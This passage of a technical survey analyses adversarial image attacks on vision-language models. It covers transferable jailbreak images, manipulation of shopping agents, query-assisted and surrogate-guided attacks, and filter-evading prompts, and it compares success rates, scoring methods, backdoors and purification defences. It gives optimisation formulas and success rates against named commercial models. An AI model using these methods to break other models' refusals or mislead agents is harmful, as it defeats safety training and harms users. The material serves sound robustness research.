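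A jailbreak image works because its vectors happen to push one language model away from refusing, and it usually depicts nothing that would lead a model to comply. Nothing in training makes different models react alike to such vectors, so the effect depends on the projector's exact output. This would explain why sharing an encoder did not help attacks transfer in Schaeffer's experiments, although feature matching seems to work because encoders resemble each other.

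Several other results support this. Visible writing, which all these models have learned to read, can change the behaviour of many of them, as it did in the document attacks in *Repeat-After-Me*. An attack on shopping agents, which operate a store's website or app for a customer, is an intermediate case. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, told agents to buy the cheaper of two products and altered the picture of the expensive one. One part of their loss moved the picture's vector towards those of low-cost goods, and the other rewarded a click on the expensive product. On an open agent, either part alone succeeded less than half the time, while both together succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The attack also transferred to commercial models to some extent. An agent fooled in this way may still be acting on the customer's instruction but misreading the picture.

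There is also reason for doubt, because jailbreak studies and feature-matching studies differ in much more than the goal. Feature-matching attacks crop the image at random, combine carefully chosen encoders and tailor each image to one scene, whereas Schaeffer's images had to work for every request and were made with a fairly plain optimiser. Gupta and colleagues list three ways the images that transfer differ from Schaeffer's: some change the picture's meaning, some aim only at generally toxic output, and some target a single result rather than working universally. They say it is unclear which of these matters most. A fair test would keep the surrogates, image processing and target models the same and change only the attacker's goal.

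The projector can't fully explain the poor transfer either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rando and colleagues, which found that jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models that process images and text together from the start, without a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images in dissimilar ways, but they did not test any. They also raise the possibility that representations become more alike as models grow, as some researchers believe. If so, jailbreak images might transfer better between future models.

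### What a mismatched encoder costs

Attacks that change a model's visual input also weaken when the surrogate's encoder differs from the target's. Qian and Kang tested their shopping attack on four encoders, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Target's encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

Qian and Kang call this comparison preliminary and its values indicative, not a definitive estimate of transfer between encoders. The CLIP figure also matches their white-box result, so the drop from 82 per cent probably reflects both leaving the model the attack was built on and changing the type of encoder. Even so, the attack kept about half its strength on encoders it was not designed for. On a clean page, an agent chose the expensive product only about 4 per cent of the time.

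Adding a second surrogate recovered much of the success rate lost on commercial models. Images built on Qwen-VL alone succeeded 13 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 11 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding LLaVA-1.6 raised these rates to 41, 39 and 35 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on clean pages. The test was easier for the attacker than a real purchase would be, because the model only had to pick a position on one screenshot and the attacker knew the page's layout.

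A better optimiser can also compensate for a poor match between surrogate and target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* tested attacks on models that match photographs with captions. When plain PGD used one version of CLIP as the surrogate, the images it produced made that model choose the wrong caption 70 per cent of the time. The same images succeeded only 13 per cent of the time on a version of CLIP with a different kind of image network, and 3 per cent on ALBEF, which combines images and text more closely.

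The method that *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* proposes, DeBias-Attack, tries to separate the useful part of the surrogate's gradient from the part that reflects its quirks. It first optimises a perturbation on an image with almost no content, which is the average of all the photographs in the dataset plus a little noise. This perturbation can't depend much on what a picture shows, so its gradient r gives an estimate of the surrogate's own bias. The attack then removes most of the component of the ordinary gradient g that points along r:

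corrected direction = g − 0.9 · c · r, where c = (g · r)/‖r‖²

If g and r point in opposing directions, DeBias-Attack sets c to zero and leaves the gradient unchanged. With this correction, success on ALBEF reached 62 per cent. Some of the improvement over plain PGD comes from replacing a word in the caption, which DeBias-Attack also does. But the best earlier method that changes both image and text reached 52 per cent, so most of the loss from a mismatched surrogate evidently came from the crude attack rather than from the mismatch itself.

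This also weakens the inference about goals. Attacks on a model's visual perception can fail almost completely when the method is poor, so jailbreak images might also have failed in good part because of the methods researchers have tried.

### UltraBreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Its attack, UltraBreak, builds one image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, and uses that image with every request. At each step the attack rotates, resizes and moves the image at random, and it penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These restrictions are much like those that follow from Schaeffer's argument about excess freedom.

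UltraBreak also relaxes the text loss. Instead of demanding exact tokens, it rewards output with a similar meaning:

loss = average over positions t of [1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)]

Here μₜ is the average of the word vectors for the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the surrogate gives each token at position t. The vector eₜ is a weighted average of the vectors for the target text's tokens from that position onwards. An answer can therefore score well even if its wording differs from the target's. Both changes seem to matter. Removing the restrictions on the image raised success on the surrogate from 82 to 90 per cent on one set of requests, but lowered average success on other models from 72 to 52 per cent.

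UltraBreak also wraps each request in a fixed text template that pushes the model towards complying, so the attack does not rely on the image alone. Cui and colleagues measured how often the template works without the image. The table shows results on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target model | Request alone | With the template | With the template and image |
|---|---|---|---|
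| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 93% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The text template accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on LLaVA-1.6, but the image accounted for most of it on the other three models. Averaged over these four models, the template alone succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time and the full attack 57.6 per cent. On SafeBench, another set of requests, the averages were 40.8 and 71.8 per cent, and the models complied about 41 per cent of the time with no attack. Adding the image raised the average success rate by roughly 30 percentage points on both sets, which is good evidence that a jailbreak image can transfer between open models that are not near-copies.

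With the restrictions, the optimised image develops patterns that resemble letters, whereas it otherwise has no visible structure. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns work on many models because VLMs learn to read text. If so, UltraBreak partly supports the distinction between seeing and doing, because its image changes behaviour by using something that different models have all learned to recognise. However, the pattern is plainly visible, so the attack is little evidence about faint perturbations.

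UltraBreak did much less on commercial models.

| Target model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

On the first three models, which are small or old, average success rose from 20 to 32.3 per cent. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests in this test, which may be why the models complied fairly often without an attack. They report no results for the template alone on commercial models, so it's unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the text and how much from the image. On GPT-5 the gain was two points, which is probably a single request, since most of the rates are multiples of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often under attack than without it.

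Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the size difference between the surrogate and these larger models. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. Stronger safety training could explain the failure equally well. An attacker could find out by repeating the attack on a much larger open model, which Cui and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

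### FORCE and Multi-Faceted Attack

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, examined why ordinary jailbreak images are so fragile. They built images on LLaVA-1.5 with PGD, allowing changes of up to 32/255, and then slightly altered either the image or the model. Shifting the model's weights by 0.0002 could make the attack fail, and a different model differs from the surrogate by far more than that.

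The FORCE paper traces the fragility to two sources. First, the attack depended heavily on exact values in the language model's early layers. When an ordinary image's representation was mixed in at the 11th layer, the attack worked only if the mixture stayed more than 90 per cent adversarial, whereas at the 31st layer it still worked with 40 per cent of the ordinary image's representation. Second, the attack relied increasingly on fine pixel-level detail that carries little meaning as the optimisation went on. FORCE modifies PGD to find images that tolerate more variation in the early layers, and scales down fine detail when it becomes too influential.

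FORCE used plain requests with no template, so the text gave the attack no extra help. It paired each request with up to 100 different images and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked. The ranges below cover three sets of requests.

| Target model | Plain PGD | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–1% | 1–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–3% | 1–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4–16% | 6–19% |

With a single image per request, FORCE succeeded on 2 per cent of one set of requests against GPT-5, 3 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the large relative improvements over PGD amount to one or two more successful requests out of 100.

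The main results also include no comparison with an unaltered image. This omission matters when the attacker gets 100 attempts, because a model that samples its answers may comply once by chance. On AdvBench, FORCE succeeded 44 per cent of the time against LLaVA-1.6, but Cui and colleagues found that the same model complied with 21 per cent of AdvBench requests in a single attempt with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier claim of transfer by Niu and colleagues. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without any image, its answer was almost identical to the supposed jailbreak.

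*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the highest success rate on commercial models, at 52.8 per cent. Across all 17 open and commercial VLMs tested, the attack succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time. Some of these models had filters that screen both requests and answers.

The attack combines two pieces of text with an adversarial image. One piece of text hides the harmful request inside an innocent-looking task, and the other is a string of characters that misleads the filters. The image is built on a single vision encoder and is meant to act like a hidden instruction to the model. Yang and colleagues say that such images transfer broadly to models they were not built on. That would count against the idea that only changes to what a model sees transfer well, since this image is supposed to change what the model does.

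The overall success rates don't show how much each component contributes, because they measure all three together. Yang and colleagues describe the disguised task as central to the attack. Across the five wordings of it they tried, Llama 4 Scout produced harmful content 55 to 68 per cent of the time and Grok 2 Vision 80 to 90 per cent. Text may therefore account for much of the 52.8 per cent success rate on commercial models, and an attacker with only the image would probably do considerably worse.

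## Attacks that combine two kinds of access

The four threat models describe kinds of access, and one attacker can have several. For example, an attacker might craft an image on a surrogate model and refine it using the target's replies, or have an exact copy of one component of the target and guess the rest. The target's owner needs to know which kind of access makes the attack succeed, because removing the other kind would do little to stop it.

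### AttackVLM: starting from a surrogate's image

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents AttackVLM, an early attack on VLMs that combines transfer and queries. The attacker sees only the target model's text output and tries to make it match a chosen sentence. They can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but cannot alter the user's question.

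The transfer stage turns the chosen sentence into a picture with a public image generator, then alters the photograph to match that picture on a surrogate encoder. Zhao and colleagues also tried matching the photograph directly to the sentence. This gave much higher similarity on the surrogates but did worse on all six targets, apparently because it overfitted to the surrogates.

The query stage starts from the resulting image. A text encoder measures how similar the target's reply is to the chosen sentence, and AttackVLM estimates the gradient of this similarity from random directions. With 100 directions for each of eight steps, the attack sends about 800 queries. The table shows the average similarity at each stage.

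| Target | Clean image | After transfer | After queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Transfer produced most of the gain on BLIP and UniDiffuser. BLIP was also one of the surrogates, which may explain its result. On Img2Prompt and LLaVA, transfer achieved almost nothing and the queries produced nearly all the gain. The queries' success is surprising, because 100 random directions give a very poor estimate of the gradient for an image of LLaVA's size. Some of the gain may be due to the choice of measure, because the query stage maximised much the same kind of similarity score that Zhao and colleagues then used to judge the result.

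They also divided a fixed pixel budget between the two stages on UniDiffuser, and a mixture did better than either stage alone.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reran AttackVLM in 2026 with 800 queries per image, and its success rates were 3 per cent on GPT-5, 2 per cent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The transfer stage alone did about as well, at 4, 1 and 3 per cent, so the queries did not make up for a poor starting image. The retest doesn't show whether they would improve a good one, because it used a single CLIP encoder and the original matching method, which later transfer attacks have far surpassed.

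### Using a surrogate's gradient to narrow the search

An attacker can also use a surrogate to guide the choice of directions throughout the search. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* for attackers who see only a classifier's label.

For any direction θ away from the original photograph, let g(θ) be the distance the attacker must go before the label becomes wrong. The attacker wants the direction with the shortest distance. Measuring g(θ) takes a binary search over several queries, but once it is known, comparing θ with a nearby direction takes only one. The attacker tilts θ slightly, keeps the distance the same and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the tilted direction has a shorter distance. Sign-OPT, an existing attack, tests about 200 random tilts this way and combines the results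 to estimate the gradient of g.

Ma and colleagues add a tilt p computed from the surrogate's gradient. Their method, Prior-OPT, first combines the random tilts into a single direction r, at right angles to p, and then measures the slope along both, using a small step σ:

estimate = [(g(θ + σp) − g(θ))/σ] · p + [(g(θ + σr) − g(θ))/σ] · r

The measured slopes set the weights, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance how good the surrogate is. A useless surrogate gets a weight near zero, and one that points the wrong way gets a negative weight.

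The gain depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. With d pixel values and q directions in total, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is:

α² + (1 − α²) · [1 + (2/π)(q − 2)]/(d − 1)

The surrogate contributes α², and the random tilts contribute the rest. For a 224-by-224 image and 200 directions, random tilts alone give a typical cosine of 0.03. Adding a surrogate with α = 0.1, a weak match, raises it to 0.10. Reaching that accuracy with random tilts alone would take about 2,560 of them, whereas measuring the two slopes adds only some tens of queries. The surrogate improves the estimate whenever α exceeds roughly 0.002, the typical cosine for a single random direction.

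Ma and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, which they turned into a classifier by comparing each image with 1,000 class names. The surrogates were ordinary image classifiers trained on category labels instead of captions. An attack counted as successful if the root-mean-square change per pixel value was no more than about 8/255.

| Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
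| None (Sign-OPT) | 13.4% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 34.9% | 51.4% |
| ConViT | 29.2% | 43.3% | 58.9% |
| Five classifiers | 39.2% | 63.0% | 89.8% |

An attack using one surrogate model achieved more with 1,000 queries than an attack with no surrogate did with 10,000. The test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates had classified correctly, which may have helped a little.

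The savings were smaller in targeted attacks on another image classifier, GC ViT. With two surrogates, Prior-OPT succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time after 5,000 queries, compared with 8.5 per cent for Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, both were at about 61 per cent, so the surrogates here made the attack faster without raising its eventual success rate. A version that used the two surrogates' gradients but no random tilts stalled at 12.7 per cent.

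Starting from a surrogate's adversarial image, as AttackVLM does, also helped only temporarily. In untargeted attacks on the classifier Inception-v4, it roughly halved the average size of the perturbation after 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT had found slightly smaller perturbations without starting from such an image.

CLIP returned one of 1,000 labels in these tests, so they provide little direct evidence about VLMs that answer in free text. But the arithmetic suggests that a surrogate could greatly help an attacker who sees only text. A step along a direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.1 changes the loss about 50 times as much as an equally long step in a typical random direction. The number of replies needed to detect a change in probability falls with the square of the change, so each comparison could need over 2,000 times fewer replies. The multimillion-dollar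 estimates for faint pixel attacks without probabilities would then be too high. This assumes that the surrogate's gradient has that cosine with the target's, which nobody outside the companies can measure for GPT, Gemini or Claude. The cosine may be close to zero for jailbreak images, which transfer poorly.

### Asking the target where to perturb

VISTA, an attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, uses model replies without estimating a gradient from them. The version that queries the target differs from the pure transfer version only in which model answers the questions.

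The attacker first asks the model for a plain description of the source image, then covers 40 regions in turn with a grey square and asks three questions about each resulting image. One asks for another plain description, one tests whether the model will recognise the attacker's chosen subject, and one openly suggests that subject. This takes 121 queries. A region scores highly if covering it changes the description or makes the model more likely to report the chosen subject.

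The scores determine how much the pixels in each region may change, up to 16/255. All the gradients come from eight surrogate encoders. A grey square can visibly alter the reply, but a faint perturbation usually cannot.

| Source of the answers | Regions covered | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 40 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL | 40 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
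| Qwen2.5-VL | 40 | 92% | 80% | 62% |
| The target | 20 | 90% | 79% | 59% |

Querying the target instead of Qwen3-VL raised the success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points on each model. With 100 images per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every case. On Claude, for instance, they run from 60 to 78 per cent with the target's answers and from 54 to 73 per cent with Qwen3-VL's. Over all 300 attempts, the rates were 84 and 79 per cent. The gain is probably real, since it appears on all three models, but it could be due to chance.

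The attack was slightly less effective when it queried the target about only 20 regions, which takes 61 queries, than when it queried a different model, Qwen3-VL, about 40. Covering more than 40 regions brought little further benefit.

Removing the map altogether cut success from 70 to 19 per cent on Claude, and by 6 points or fewer on the other two models. So VISTA depends heavily on some model's answers in the hardest case, but an open model can supply nearly all of what it needs. It is best seen as a transfer attack with an optional query stage. The 121 queries cost the attacker 15 to 21 cents per image, and blocking them would leave most of the threat in place.

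### Holding an exact copy of one component

Some attackers have white-box access to part of the target. A company might build a closed product around a public vision encoder and keep only the language model private. An attacker who identifies the encoder can download it and compute a feature loss on the same weights the product uses.

An attacker may need access only to the vision encoder, not the rest of the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a gradient attack that operates only on the encoder. It remained highly effective on several VLMs while using much less memory and time than an attack through the whole model. The main purpose was efficiency, but the method also suits an attacker who can access only the encoder.

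Attackers can also use a public projector. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* presents IPGA, which attacks through a projector called the Q-Former. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, each of which gathers information about some aspect of the image. Developers train it first on images paired with text, then connected to a particular language model. IPGA uses the public version from after the first stage, before it is specialised to any language model. It changes the image so that the Q-Former's output matches the attacker's sentence, the sentence becomes more probable as a caption, and the Q-Former classifies the two as a match. Another loss term matches the image to the sentence at the encoder.

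The paper calls this black-box access. In its tests on open models, however, every attack used the target's own vision encoder as part of the surrogate. The table shows how often the attacks produced a chosen caption with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

| Target | Projector | Best earlier attack | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% |
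| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | Linear | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The earlier attacks also used the same encoder as the target models and already succeeded fairly often. Adding the Q-Former raised the success rate by 6 to 13 points on models with a fine-tuned version of it, and by 2 to 6 points on models with a different kind of projector. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the shared encoder, and a related projector adds some more.

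On commercial models, the paper reports success rates for the narrower task of changing the answer to one question, such as the colour of a coat, without changing the answer to another. IPGA succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 10.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5. A variant designed to protect the unrelated content succeeded 16.6 and 8.2 per cent of the time. On the five open models, the two methods succeeded between 52 and 86 per cent of the time. An obvious explanation for the drop is that the attacker no longer has the target's exact encoder, but the commercial models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect.

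These results do not establish that GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 contains a public encoder or projector. OpenAI has not published the design of its encoder, and transfer attacks can succeed on commercial models whose encoders are only similar to public ones. Reuse of public components is therefore an assumption for the leading closed models, though a much safer one for a product that a smaller company has built on an open-weight model.

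The attacker's access also depends on whether the model's owner has changed the public encoder. An attacker has white-box access to that component if the owner kept it frozen, but if the owner trained it further, as Qwen did with SigLIP-2, the public version is only a surrogate, though probably a good one. To look for evidence of an exact match, an outsider could make adversarial images against several public encoders, allowing only very small pixel changes, and test them on the target. If the images made with one encoder worked far better than the rest, the target would probably contain that encoder or a closely related one.

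### Does "grey-box" name one threat model?

Authors use "grey-box" for several different threat models and disagree about which ones. Some of the attackers in the table below have what most people would call partial access, yet the researchers who study them call it "black-box". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this variation by writing of "varying degrees of black-box access".

| What the attacker has | What authors call it | What the owner could do |
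|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, but no weights | Grey-box in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, black-box for NIST | Withhold the probabilities |
| The architecture, but no weights | Grey-box for Ye and colleagues | Keep the design secret |
| An exact copy of the vision encoder | Black-box in the IPGA paper | Retrain or replace the encoder |
| All the weights, but not the preprocessing | Black-box for Malik and colleagues | Harden the model |
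| Surrogates and the target's text replies | Black-box for Zhao and colleagues, "query-assisted transfer" for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Limit or monitor queries |

The term "grey-box" is also misleading because these attackers can't be ranked on a single scale from no access to full access. An attacker with the exact encoder can make the model misinterpret an image as a different scene without sending any queries, but can't tell how close an image is to making the model comply with a harmful request. An attacker with output probabilities can measure that, but needs thousands of queries to find a useful change to the pixels. A defence against one may do nothing to stop the other.

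## How far reported success rates can be compared

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that pass some test. Published rates for these attacks range from 0 to 100 per cent, but researchers use very different tests, so the rates alone are not a reliable way to rank the attacks.

### How researchers score a reply

Most studies use one of four scores:

- Keyword matching: researchers count how many of the target picture's keywords appear in the model's description.
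- Caption similarity: another language model, the judge, rates from 0 to 1 how closely the model's descriptions of the altered image and the target picture match.
- Accuracy on questions: researchers ask about the original picture and measure how many more answers are wrong after the attack.
- Compliance: people or a judge read the model's answers to harmful requests and decide whether it complied.

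Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a bus so that a model will describe it as "two children eating cake in a kitchen", and the model answers "two adults eating sandwiches in a park". In their tests of M-Attack, Li and colleagues instructed the judge to give 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content. Suppose the judge gives this answer 0.4.

| Rule | Verdict |
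|---|---|
| At least one of the keywords "child", "eating" and "cake" | Success |
| More than half of the keywords | Failure |
| Similarity above 0.3 | Success |
| Similarity above 0.5 | Failure |
| Reply no longer fits the original photograph (untargeted) | Success |

The threshold matters just as much in real tests. On 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4 at both 0.4 and 0.5, 39.9 at 0.7 and 5.6 at 0.9. The judge apparently used only a few round scores, so raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 reclassified about a quarter of the images, but raising it to 0.5 made no further difference. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5, an earlier transfer attack called AnyAttack had a higher success rate than M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1 against 19.4 per cent) but a lower one at 0.5 (4.6 against 5.5 per cent).

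A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. In the main test on 100 images, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 95 times by this rule, but only 82 descriptions contained a keyword from the list. At least 13 of the descriptions counted as successes therefore contained none.

Success rates also vary with the judge. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, had four language models judge whether each of 100 captions fitted its picture. Pairs of judges agreed on 84 to 98 per cent of captions, so changing the judge could move a success rate by up to 16 points.

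Success rates for untargeted attacks also need a baseline, because models make mistakes without any attack. Zhang and colleagues report a 93.6 per cent success rate for their attack, GDA, on questions put to BLIP-2, but by the same measure the model failed on 88.8 per cent of clean images. They also attacked 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly among four diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 per cent. They give no error rate for the clean X-rays, and random guessing among the four diagnoses would get 75 per cent wrong.

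The same attack can also look much weaker on one measure than on another. In Nie and colleagues' tests on GPT 5.4, M-Attack planted the chosen scene 29.1 per cent of the time and O-Attack 77.2 per cent. When they asked the model questions about the original pictures, its accuracy fell from 69.6 per cent on clean images to 35.9 per cent with M-Attack and 21.9 per cent with O-Attack. M-Attack therefore planted the scene less than 40 per cent as often as O-Attack, but reduced accuracy by about 70 per cent as much.

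Compliance scores also depend on the test used. A stream of insults could count as a successful attack under Carlini's early test, which only checked for chosen toxic words, but not under Schaeffer's, which scored how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims.

### Why M-Attack's rate fell from 95 to 29 per cent

M-Attack's reported success rate was 95 per cent on GPT-4o in 2025 and 29.1 per cent on GPT 5.4 in 2026. OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem, but differences between the two tests could also explain some of the drop. The threshold and the number of images changed along with the model, and the target pictures and the judge may have changed too. Both tests allowed pixel changes of 16/255, ran 300 steps on the same three CLIP encoders, took source photographs from the same 2017 competition and gave the judge the same instructions.

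| Test of M-Attack | Model | Images | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, main test | GPT-4o | 100 | Similarity above 0.3 | 95% |
| Li, larger test | GPT-4o | 1,000 | Similarity above 0.3 | 86.8% |
| Li, larger test | GPT-4o | 1,000 | Similarity above 0.5 | 61.4% |
| Nie | GPT 5.4 | 1,000 | Similarity above 0.5 | 29.1% |

Using more images accounts for 8 points of the 66-point drop, slightly more than chance would normally produce, and the stricter threshold accounts for 25. About half of the drop therefore occurs on GPT-4o, before the switch to the newer model.

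An independent test confirms how much the success rate depends on the scoring. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reran M-Attack on GPT-4o with the same pixel budget and the same kind of surrogates, but with 100 other photographs and a different judging method. M-Attack misled the model 87 per cent of the time but produced the chosen content only 47 per cent of the time. The second figure is close to the 54 per cent of descriptions in which Li and colleagues found more than half of the keywords.

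The remaining 32 points could come from the model, the judge or the target pictures. A stricter judge or harder pictures should have lowered the rates for other companies' models too, but those rates did not fall. The table compares M-Attack's results at a threshold of 0.5, with 1,000 images in each test.

| Company | Model in Li's test | Success rate | Model in Nie's test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
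| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 61.4% | GPT 5.4 | 29.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.4% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% |
| Average | | 37.1% | | 36.7% |

The average success rate hardly changed. Newer models were not generally harder to fool with M-Attack, and most of the remaining drop on GPT probably reflects a real difference between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4.

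GPT-5.4 may be harder than GPT-4o to steer towards a chosen scene, but no harder to confuse. Zhang and colleagues tested four untargeted attacks on both models. GDA succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 81.7 per cent on GPT-5.4. Two of the other attacks did 7 to 8 percentage points better on GPT-5.4, and one did about the same. M-Attack's effect on GPT-5.4's answers to questions also fits this explanation.

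On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported a success rate of 9 per cent for M-Attack, while Nie and colleagues reported 42.8 per cent, even though Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the looser threshold. Two groups' results can therefore differ by more than 30 points for reasons that neither has identified. This difference is about as large as the drop still to be explained on GPT, which is a reason for caution.

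### What has to match

Attacks must at least share a goal for their success rates to be comparable. In Wang and colleagues' rerun on Claude 3.5, M-Attack caused a wrong description 52 per cent of the time and the attacker's chosen description 7 per cent of the time. Comparing one attack's rate of wrong descriptions with another's rate of chosen descriptions would be meaningless, and comparing either with a jailbreak rate would be worse.

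Success rates are also comparable only when the attacks use the same pixel budget. Li and colleagues measured success rates on GPT-4o of 26 per cent at 4/255, 82 per cent at 8/255 and 95 per cent at 16/255. On Claude 3.5 the rates at the same budgets were 1, 5 and 29 per cent, so the effect of a larger budget depends on the model.

Even the same stated budget can mean different things. GDA's 8/255 is an average over the image, and the attack gives more of it to the areas that a caption of the picture mentions. If a pixel's relevance is m times the average, its limit in units of 1/255 is:

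limit = 1.6 + 6.4m

An irrelevant pixel can change by at most 1.6 on the 0–255 scale, while one with twice the average relevance can change by up to 14.4. The larger change would be impossible in an ordinary L∞ attack at 8/255, which limits every pixel's change to 8.

Success rates also depend on the attacker's effort. At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time in Li's test and 4 per cent in Wang's, which ran 100 steps instead of 300 and used a stricter score. GDA's success rate on GPT-4o was 16.6 per cent with one surrogate and 80.0 per cent with three surrogates and random changes to the image during optimisation.

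A study may also count an attack as successful if any of several images works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87 per cent. Attempts on the same request are rarely independent, because some requests are much easier than others. FORCE, for example, succeeded on no more than 3 per cent of requests to GPT-5, even with up to 100 images for each. A fair comparison would still report the success rate for a single image alongside the rate for the best of several.

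In jailbreak tests, the text prompt can account for much of an attack's success rate, as UltraBreak's text template did on LLaVA-1.6. If one attack uses such a template and another doesn't, the difference between their success rates is weak evidence of which attack's images are more effective.

### Why a backdoor rate and a transfer rate measure different things

BackdoorVLM's text triggers worked nearly 100 per cent of the time on most goals, while O-Attack averaged 77 per cent on ten commercial models. The backdoor is not necessarily the greater threat, because its rate assumes that the attacker has already poisoned the training. An outsider's overall chance is:

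chance of planting the backdoor × success rate once it is planted

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in 1,000 attempts to poison a company's training data leaves a working backdoor in the released model. Even if the trigger always worked, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 0.1 per cent. O-Attack's 77 per cent does not need to be reduced in this way, because the attacker only has to download public encoders and submit an image.

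However, a backdoor that does survive could be far more useful. The attacker can reuse its trigger for as long as the owner serves the model, whereas O-Attack takes about four minutes to build each new image.

The two rates also come from different kinds of sample. A researcher who tests a trigger on 1,000 images sends them all to one poisoned model, so the success rate measures how reliably that model responds to the trigger, but not how often the same poisoning would work in another training run. O-Attack tries to build a separate attack for each of its 1,000 images, so its success rate measures how often the method works on a given model.

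### From the test image to a deployed product

Products often resize or compress uploaded images. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so adjacent changes of +8 and −8 cancel out, while a change of +8 across a broad area survives. JPEG compression also discards much of the fine detail.

Reducing the number of colour levels removes less of the attack. With 4 bits per value, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 units apart. A change of 8 moves a value to the next level slightly less than half of the time, but each move changes it by 17. The average change is still 8, so much of the attack remains.

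Purification tries to remove the perturbation with a learned model. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator, ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the image, and NRP uses a network trained to clean attacked images. Two studies from 2026 tested these defences at a stated budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over the models in each study.

| Defence | SGHA-Attack: chosen content, six open models | GDA: any wrong description, eight models |
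|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 42.0% |
| Fewer colour levels | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| JPEG compression | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| NRP | not tested | 30.8% |
| ComDefend | 25.2% | not tested |
| DiffPure | 16.0% | 25.8% |

For GDA without a defence, Zhang and colleagues print an average of 43.25 per cent, but their figures for the eight models average 42.0.

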